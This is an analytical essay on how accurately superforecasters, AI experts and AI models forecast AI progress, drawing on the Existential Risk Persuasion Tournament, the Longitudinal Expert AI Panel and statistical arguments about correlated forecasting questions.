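Nobody has tested whether the course improves superforecasters' accuracy, because the project gave it to all of them. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they maintained their high accuracy for two years. Their elite teammates and more frequent updating could explain that even if the course had no effect.

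## Superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Good Judgment Project chose and tested its superforecasters on questions about world politics. An organisation that wants forecasts about AI needs to know whether superforecasters are also accurate on that subject, and whether AI experts would be more accurate. An earlier review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found it unclear whether generalist forecasters outperform experts.

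In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers also developed the Forecasting Proficiency Test, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. It was the first large tournament in which superforecasters, chosen for their record on geopolitical questions, made forecasts about AI alongside experts on the subject.

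### How the tournament worked

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though one of the institute's posts swaps the two figures. Good Judgment Inc., which maintains the pool of superforecasters, helped recruit them. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the institute's later expert panel, most of the pool became superforecasters through the Good Judgment Project and the rest through the company's public forecasting site. Many of the superforecasters had therefore earned that title at least seven years before the XPT.

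The institute recruited its experts by advertising and contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. It chose all 80 for their knowledge of a subject, but only some were AI experts. In its call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the institute asked people to express interest by answering questions about their views on existential risk. People who respond to such a call may expect more dramatic change than their colleagues, so the experts weren't necessarily typical of their fields.

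The institute describes the process as having four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's results, gives the main steps:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They joined online groups of their own type, with superforecasters in some groups and experts in others.
3. The institute merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The members debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts.

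The tournament rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. Participants wrote explanations of their forecasts to move other people's views in the right direction. In principle, an AI expert who explained a recent breakthrough well enough to improve the superforecasters' forecasts would earn credit for it. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, but it had 59 questions, so someone who spent 40 hours would have had about 40 minutes for each.

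Some of the AI questions were about technical progress, such as scores on standard tests (benchmarks) or the year AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Others were about AI's effects on society, such as when an AI-written book would become a New York Times bestseller and what share of adults would be in the labour force. Participants also estimated the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100.

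### Overall accuracy

By mid-2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of 172 questions. (The total is higher than 59, probably because many of the 59 questions asked about several dates.) The resolved questions covered renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and AI. The institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

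Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the groups were equally good. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 89 people with 80 has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, before allowing for luck in which questions resolved. The true difference could be anything from about zero to almost half a standard deviation, about as large as the benefit of the Good Judgment Project's one-hour course.

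The institute also tested a sample of educated members of the public. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Knowledge, interest in the questions and dozens of hours of work are more likely to explain the participants' lead than selection on a forecasting record, because the experts, who were not selected that way, had a similar lead to the superforecasters.

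Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a forecaster who started from the status quo and departed from it only for a good reason should have done at least as well as the no-change method. The Good Judgment Project taught people to begin with historical trends, so training may be able to correct this weakness, though the XPT didn't test that.

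Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This difference was over five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

### The AI forecasts

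Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The institute scored forecasts of AI performance on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension questions about long texts). The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

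| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark figures are presumably the probabilities that each group gave to AI scoring at least as high as it did. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures on such questions should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so a single figure of 21% or 25% is unremarkable. It is more worrying that all three figures were below 50% for both groups.

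If the three benchmarks were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters on all three (20.1% or lower) less than 1% of the time, and as badly as the experts (43.5% or lower) about 8% of the time. But one better language model can raise all three scores at once. If the scores always moved together, the results would be a single surprise, which a calibrated forecaster should expect roughly one time in ten for the superforecasters' figures and one in three for the experts'. The benchmarks are therefore fairly good evidence that superforecasters expected too little progress, but weak evidence that experts did.

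The Olympiad surprised both groups. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Scored as a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 1.91 and one of 8.6% gets 1.67, both worse than the 0.50 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

Averaging the two groups' forecasts could not have fixed this, because both were far too low. The average of about 5.5% scores 1.79, almost exactly halfway between the two groups' scores.

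The result was partly luck, though, and a single event can't prove that 2.3% was the wrong forecast. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. With a slightly less favourable set of problems, the same models might have missed the gold medal, and both groups' low probabilities would have looked sensible.

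### Knowledge or optimism?

AI experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, or because specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field and AI did change rapidly. The climate questions give some support to the second explanation. The figures below are median forecasts for 2024.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
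| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters expected less progress than experts did on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI. The two groups were nearly tied in overall accuracy, possibly because these differences cancelled out. A panel's accuracy could therefore depend heavily on whether the technology it studies is advancing quickly.

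However, experts knew some things that superforecasters had missed. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared the groups' forecasts for the MATH benchmark. Shortly before the first forecasts were due, the model Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50%. In the first stage, superforecasters saw only a 5% chance that the best score for 2024 would exceed 55%. It reached 69.6% by June 2023. AI experts had made much higher forecasts from the start.

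Steinhardt suggests that experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time, and that some superforecasters may have run out of time. Superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the final stage, perhaps because experts told them about Minerva, but they also had another three months to find out for themselves.

Experts didn't express enough uncertainty either. In August 2023, the public forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that the MMLU score would. It gave 25% and 50% chances that the scores would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentiles. All four probabilities should have been about 5% if Metaculus was right and both groups were well calibrated.

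Steinhardt made his own forecast for MATH in 2024. His median of 80.7% was almost the same as the AI experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a score above his 95th percentile. He attributes his difference from the experts mainly to having practised calibration more. One person's forecast is weak evidence, but it points to an option that neither group in the XPT represented, which is teaching subject experts to forecast. Steinhardt became more optimistic that experts could be accurate with some training and the right incentives.

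### Objections to the comparison

A defender of superforecasters could object that the XPT took away one of their main strengths, frequent updating. In the Good Judgment Project, they updated their forecasts far more often than other people. XPT forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so superforecasters who changed their minds about AI that winter couldn't change their forecasts.

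This objection has some merit. Superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project were already ahead in the first week of a question, so they should have been good at initial forecasts too. But those questions were about politics, where forecasters can base a first forecast on a long history of elections and coups. We can't tell from the XPT whether superforecasters would have caught up with the AI experts, or overtaken them, if they had been able to update.

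Another possible excuse, only partly true, is that AI progress sped up after the tournament in a way nobody could have foreseen. One XPT participant, commenting on Steinhardt's post, wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. So at least part of the surprise was progress that had already happened inside a company. Neither a good forecasting record nor general expertise would have revealed it, although a well-connected expert might have known.

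There was also public evidence that forecasters tended to be too cautious. In an earlier contest that Steinhardt had commissioned, forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. One XPT participant cited this as a warning not to underestimate future progress, but the final forecasts suggest that the group as a whole didn't take it seriously enough.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, though. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress when it pooled the questions in an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was right or fairly close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills. Those forecasters were looking only a year ahead and had seen the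 rapid progress of 2023 and 2024. Their success suggests that the errors of 2022 came partly from the longer horizon and partly from unfamiliarity with the subject, both of which are easier to fix than a permanent bias.

Steinhardt describes the financial reward for accuracy as small, so the incentives were fairly weak. Carelessness might explain scattered errors or a tendency to assume that little would change. It explains less well why superforecasters were further off than experts, unless the superforecasters also cared less about the AI questions. Paying forecasters more might improve their research, but they could still share the same mistaken assumptions.

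These objections make the size of the error uncertain, but a good record in geopolitical forecasting is still not enough for choosing a panel on AI. Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to all four AI outcomes. The outcomes are too closely linked to count as separate forecasting failures, but an organisation that relied on superforecasters alone in 2022 would have been less prepared for what followed than one that relied on the experts.

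The results also show why proxy scoring, which rates people by their closeness to the crowd, would be risky for a panel on AI. If the crowd had given an Olympiad gold medal a 5% chance and one person had said 40%, that person would have had a worse proxy score than people who agreed with the crowd, but a much better Brier score (0.72 against 1.81).

### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

The institute hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

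With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15, so a weak relationship could go undetected, but probably not a strong one. The accuracy scores also combined questions on every subject. People who expected rapid technological change scored better on the AI questions and worse on the climate questions. If those people also worried more about AI, these differences would tend to cancel out in their overall scores. Using only the AI questions would avoid this, but with so few results, the scores would mostly reflect how fast each person had expected AI to advance.

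Near-term questions can distinguish between two views of the future only if people who hold them make different near-term forecasts. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed considerably more about near-term AI developments than about the risks of AI. Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster in 2070 and someone who expects it to remain harmless may make the same forecast for a benchmark in 2024.

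The groups did differ on the Olympiad question. Experts gave the outcome a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. By Bayes' rule, someone who was undecided between the two forecasts before the medal should be about 79% confident in the experts' forecast after it. But this applies only to forecasts of AI's mathematical ability. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe also depends on how governments and companies respond to it, and superforecasters may understand those responses better than people who build AI.

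*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the tournament was meant to make the two groups converge by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction.

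Karger and colleagues think that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because on distant questions the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. They cite as evidence that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern would also fit a sincere belief that AI will be fairly harmless until it becomes much more capable. These people also overestimated how worried other participants were, but that doesn't show they were wrong about AI.

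The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. It reports that the concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that could settle the disagreement, focusing on events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

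The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, when the institute can compare the accuracy of forecasts made about three years ahead with those made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

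## Assembling a panel to forecast AI progress: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT recorded what people expected of AI in 2022, and its participants could not revise their forecasts as the technology changed. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that forecasts AI progress about once a month and will run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), the institute's paper on the first three surveys, describes the project as in many ways a follow-up to the XPT.

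### Who is on the panel

| Group | Members | Main source | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 339 | Citations, conference papers, employers | $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment Inc.'s pool | $83 | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | Keen participants in the institute's earlier studies | $8 | 29 minutes |

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers were likely to consult, so it approached highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, people who had worked on leading AI models or at well-funded AI companies, and staff at policy institutes. The 339 participants include 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists.

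Of the about 4,000 experts on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The other 59 experts on the panel presumably came mostly through colleagues' recommendations, which the institute also accepted. Superforecasters were much easier to recruit, as 60 of the 67 invited took part.

Self-selection is a serious concern because so few experts accepted. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about catastrophic risks from AI is common, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who took part. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who took part.

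The institute corrects for this by giving each expert a weight. In a simplified version, every member with ties to effective altruism would count as half a person (14/28) and everyone else as about 1.2 people (86/72). The full method, called raking, repeats such adjustments for age, gender, education, experience, continent, field and employer until the weighted panel resembles the invitation list on all of these. The institute reports the weighted median forecast. It is reassuring that the weights barely changed the results, but they can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

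These weights don't depend on accuracy. The institute chooses experts for their standing in the field and doesn't require a forecasting test or course. It does screen for effort, and removed two experts and 35 members of the public who both averaged under 15 minutes a survey and wrote fewer than 10 words per explanation.

### How members forecast

Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. Members work alone, answer nearly all the questions, and give one forecast for each within a short period. They therefore lack teammates and frequent updating, which were both associated with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. But their scores are easy to compare, because nobody can pick easy questions or gain an advantage by answering late. The institute pays prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations.

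Every question comes with background information, past figures where they exist, and instructions for expressing uncertainty. This gives members some of what a forecasting course would teach them, such as starting from historical data, but it also gives them all the same starting point. For a question about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, the institute showed members a current figure of 2%, from an early version of a study. The revised version implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, nine times the figure they saw. If the experts were thinking in multiples, the revised figure would have led them to forecast about 37%. Averaging their forecasts can't remove this kind of error, because they all saw the same number.

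### Forecasts and outcomes so far

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, and when that length would reach eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the median forecasts.

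| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With almost eight months of the year left, that was above the public's median forecast and within 18 minutes of the experts' and 24 minutes of the superforecasters'.

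The question was about the end of the year, so this result alone didn't prove the experts or superforecasters wrong. But their forecasts implied that the record would double about every seven months from April, and after 8 May it needed to rise by only about another 10% to reach the experts' median. Even if it doubled only once a year from then on, it would reach about 4.8 hours by the end of December. Members who answered in the last three days could have seen the new result, which may have made the medians slightly more accurate than they would otherwise have been.

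Experts did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed in November and December 2025 expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more, so the 2026 forecast was too low.

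However, GPT-5.2's score came from one quarter's problems, and the set changes over time, so scores on different sets may not be comparable. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a long-run success rate from about 15% to 58%.

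The best of many scores is also likely to be a lucky one. Suppose ten models each have a 14% chance of solving each problem. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one model solves five or more out of 15 is roughly 40%. The experts were forecasting the best score by any model, so a careful forecaster would have allowed for this. Some of their error may therefore have come from overlooking how benchmark records arise, which is easier to teach than how fast AI will improve.

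### Recruiting for knowledge or for record

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, though superforecasters underestimated AI progress more. In LEAP's first three surveys, the two groups mostly agreed, and where they differed, experts tended to expect slightly more progress. By the eighth survey, superforecasters expected AI to reach METR's eight-hour mark sooner than experts did. An organisation that recruits superforecasters today can't assume that their forecasts of AI progress will be cautious.

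If experts and superforecasters give similar forecasts, the practical differences between them matter more. Superforecasters are more willing to join, accept half the pay and spend twice as long on each survey. Experts may know things that outsiders don't, but several LEAP members skip questions on which they have inside information. Skipping these questions is fair to the others competing for prizes, and members may owe their employers secrecy, but the panel loses some of its best-informed forecasts.

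An organisation that only wants accurate forecasts also doesn't need hundreds of experts. If the noise in any two members' forecasts correlates at 0.3, averaging 30 people's forecasts leaves 32% of one person's noise variance, and averaging 339 people's leaves 30%. LEAP has other reasons to be large, because it aims to report what experts as a whole believe and to compare groups of them, such as computer scientists and economists. It also has to allow for dropouts, since the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds.

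If every member completed 12 surveys a year, the panel's fees would total about $870,000 a year, with more than three-quarters going to experts. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* reports a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel. Thirty experts on the same terms would cost $60,000 a year in fees.

An organisation could also add AI systems to its panel. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The institute cautions that its superforecaster data date from 2024, which makes the comparison less reliable over time. Half of each score comes from "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and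 many forecasters see a recent market probability before answering. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that the top systems may just be repackaging market prices, though the company has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services. Some models have certainly copied. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market figures it had seen. But copying doesn't easily explain the leading system's result. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), calculates that a forecaster who repeated the market figure exactly would score 70.9 on these questions, while superforecasters score 75.6 and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, scores 76.6. Even those leads could be luck, because none of the 527 entries clearly beats the market after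 a correction for testing so many. A system can also be useful without beating the market. The one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did worse than market consensus, but combining the two did better than the consensus alone. Many questions about AI have no market price, though, and without one the benchmark's own simply prompted models scored 51.5, compared with 50 for answering 50% every time. An organisation should therefore test a system on questions without prices before giving it a vote.

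### Screening and training members

An hour-long test such as the Forecasting Proficiency Test would take an expert little more time than a normal survey. At the rate LEAP pays experts, testing all 339 would cost about $77,000. A 17-minute set of cognitive tests, which kept most of the predictive power in a pilot study, would cost about $22,000.

Testing the experts would probably not be worth the money. The cognitive tests are better at separating weak forecasters from average ones than good forecasters from excellent ones, and few computer science professors are likely to be in the bottom half. Some of the most prominent people would probably refuse to take a test. The institute could instead invite members to take it after joining and use the results to weight their forecasts, without turning anyone away. A test would be more useful for choosing among hundreds of unknown applicants.

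An important advantage of a test over a record on AI questions is that expecting fast progress doesn't improve anyone's score on a number series. However, the test's forecasting questions are mostly about the next value of a familiar statistic, so people who do well on them may not foresee a sudden jump in what AI can do.

The Good Judgment Project's training course improved Brier scores by at least 6% in every season, but for people working alone, as LEAP's members do, most of that improvement came from reducing noise. Taking the median of 339 forecasts already removes most individual noise, so the same course would improve the panel's forecast much less than it would improve each member's own forecasts.

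A training course for an AI panel should target errors its members share. It could show how often past forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, and why the highest of many scores tends to be partly due to luck. Members could practise extending a trend before looking for reasons to deviate from it, since the XPT's participants failed to beat simple trend extrapolation.

Such a course could also do harm. Telling every expert that past forecasts were too low will push all their forecasts up, and if progress then slows, the whole panel will be wrong in the same direction. The institute could reduce this risk by training a randomly chosen half of its experts. With about 170 people in each half, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, near the bottom of the range that the Good Judgment Project found. The institute already runs experiments on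 the panel, such as testing different default answers in the survey form, and plans to try different question wordings.

Even with random assignment, one year of results wouldn't be enough to show whether a training course improved accuracy. A course that only made people expect faster progress would seem to work if AI happened to advance quickly, and seem to fail if it didn't.

### Why AI track records mislead

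LEAP's design also makes it possible to weight members by their results. The institute plans to identify its most accurate members, see what they believe about other topics, and show members how their own past forecasts turned out. Weighting by results would work well in a general forecasting tournament once enough questions had resolved. It is harder for AI because many of the outcomes depend on how quickly the models improve. One better model can raise the record in mathematics, programming and reading, and attract more investment. People who expected fast progress will then be right about all of these, whether or not they understood any of them.

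Statisticians measure this problem with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would give as much information. If every question's score has variance s², and the scores on any two questions have correlation r, then the average over k questions has variance s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. An average over m independent questions would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives:

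m = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

For 30 questions with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.3) = 30/9.7, or about 3.1, so they carry about as much information as three independent questions. The table shows the effective number for other cases.

| Questions asked | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
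| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the true value will differ between pairs of questions. It is probably much higher when both questions are about the same benchmark, one for 2027 and one for 2030, as is often the case in LEAP.

This can affect a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of 30 AI milestones has a 50% chance of happening by next year. Gina expects fast progress and gives each milestone 60%, while Hugo expects slow progress and gives each 40%. They are equally good forecasters, both with an expected Brier score of 0.52. But if 23 of the milestones happen, Gina ranks ahead of Hugo, with a score of 0.41 to his 0.63.

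If the milestones were unrelated, a split as uneven as 23 to 7, in either direction, would occur only about once in 200 years of such forecasting. With a correlation of 0.3, the number that happen will typically be eight or nine away from 15, so in many years one of the two will look far more skilled than the other. (The formula applies exactly here. Gina beats Hugo by 0.40 on every milestone that happens and loses by 0.40 on every one that doesn't, so the gaps between their scores are as closely linked as the outcomes.)

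An organiser who overlooked the links would become much too confident in Gina. Each milestone that happens multiplies the odds in favour of her forecasts over Hugo's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each one that doesn't happen divides them by 1.5. With 23 successes and 7 failures, the odds come to 1.5¹⁶, or about 660 to 1. If the 30 results count as only 3.1 independent ones, the exponent shrinks in proportion, from 16 to about 1.65, and the odds fall to about 2 to 1. Gina deserves somewhat more weight than Hugo after a fast year, but the evidence is far too weak to justify dropping him.

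The usual check for luck doesn't expose this problem. If the organiser splits the 30 questions at random into two halves, Gina will probably beat Hugo on both. The scores will look highly reliable because they reflect a lasting difference in how optimistic the two are about AI progress.

The same caution applies to LEAP's own misses. The jump in METR's figure and the programming score were both higher than many members expected, but together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two independent ones.

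An organiser can make forecasters' records more informative by asking more varied questions. LEAP already asks about hiring, investment, data centres and everyday use of AI as well as benchmarks, and some of these depend on laws and business decisions as much as on technical progress. Reducing the correlation between questions from 0.3 to 0.1 would make 30 questions as informative as 7.7 independent ones, up from 3.1. No number of extra questions could achieve this at a correlation of 0.3.

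The organiser can also use scores to separate general optimism about progress from the ability to judge which milestones are more likely. Gina and Hugo each gave all 30 milestones the same probability, so neither showed any of this ability. A member who expected slow progress overall, but gave the highest probabilities to the milestones that did happen, would have shown more understanding than Gina, though perhaps with a worse Brier score. The organiser could find such members by subtracting each member's average lean towards fast or slow progress before comparing them.

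Records on other subjects are another way to avoid the problem. The institute had such records for 832 of LEAP's public members, who had earlier forecast 24 short-term quantities such as US temperatures and Meta's share price. It compared the more accurate half of these members with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The two groups did not clearly differ on 50% of the forecasts, while the more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. This kind of record is therefore not just a measure of optimism about AI. Choosing members by it would not have changed the panel's forecasts much, and whether it would have made them more accurate will become clear only as the questions resolve.

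In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Himmelstein and colleagues found that a forecaster's record became a better guide than tests after about 20 questions resolved. A panel whose questions all correlate at 0.3 has the equivalent of at most 3.3 independent questions, however many it asks. The comparison is rough because the competition's questions weren't completely independent either, but it suggests that an AI panel should rely on tests and outside records for much longer than a general panel would.

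### Forecasts for 2040 and later

Many of the panel's most important forecasts concern dates so distant that nobody can score them in time to choose anyone. In the eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as commercially available AI that can outperform a top professional at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. (These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100. Allowing for that, the experts' answers imply that it becomes more likely than not in about 2057.)

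Such forecasts depend heavily on who is on the panel. Across the first three surveys, 51% of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. If an organiser kept only the people with the best scores after a year of fast AI progress, more of those with high forecasts would probably remain, and the panel's forecast for 2040 would rise.

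Short-run accuracy might still help identify people who are right about the long run, but the XPT found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about distant risks. LEAP's researchers will repeat that analysis with more people and more questions, many of which resolve in 2027 and 2030. The panel's newer surveys have moved further towards subjects that are hard to score. The ninth survey covers catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, and the tenth covers possible benefits such as longer lives.

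One of the institute's two ways of scoring questions for which good data may never exist is to have panel members judge the answer when the date arrives. The first survey, for example, asked what share of the panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. This gives members something definite to predict, but their forecasts then combine what they expect to happen with how they expect the panel to judge it. Suppose a member sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and thinks a panellist would report rapid progress 90% of the time if it happened and 15% of the time if progress was slower. She should then expect 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30% of the panel to choose "rapid", which a reader could easily mistake for her estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

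The other way, which the institute plans to explore in future surveys, is to score members on how well they predict each other's forecasts. This can be done without knowing any outcomes, but like proxy scoring, it penalises anyone who is right to disagree with the rest of the panel.

Repeating a question can partly check forecasters' accuracy long before the outcome is known. A good forecaster's estimate should already include everything the forecaster expects to learn, so later revisions should be as likely to go up as down. Someone whose estimate rises every year has been predictably too low. In the first and eighth surveys, nine months apart, members rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average rating by the same people rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among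 experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. One rise could just reflect surprising news. If the averages keep rising in 2027 and 2028, the institute will have good reason to think the earlier ones were too low, twelve years before the question resolves. But the check can't identify forecasters who are wrong and never revise their estimates.
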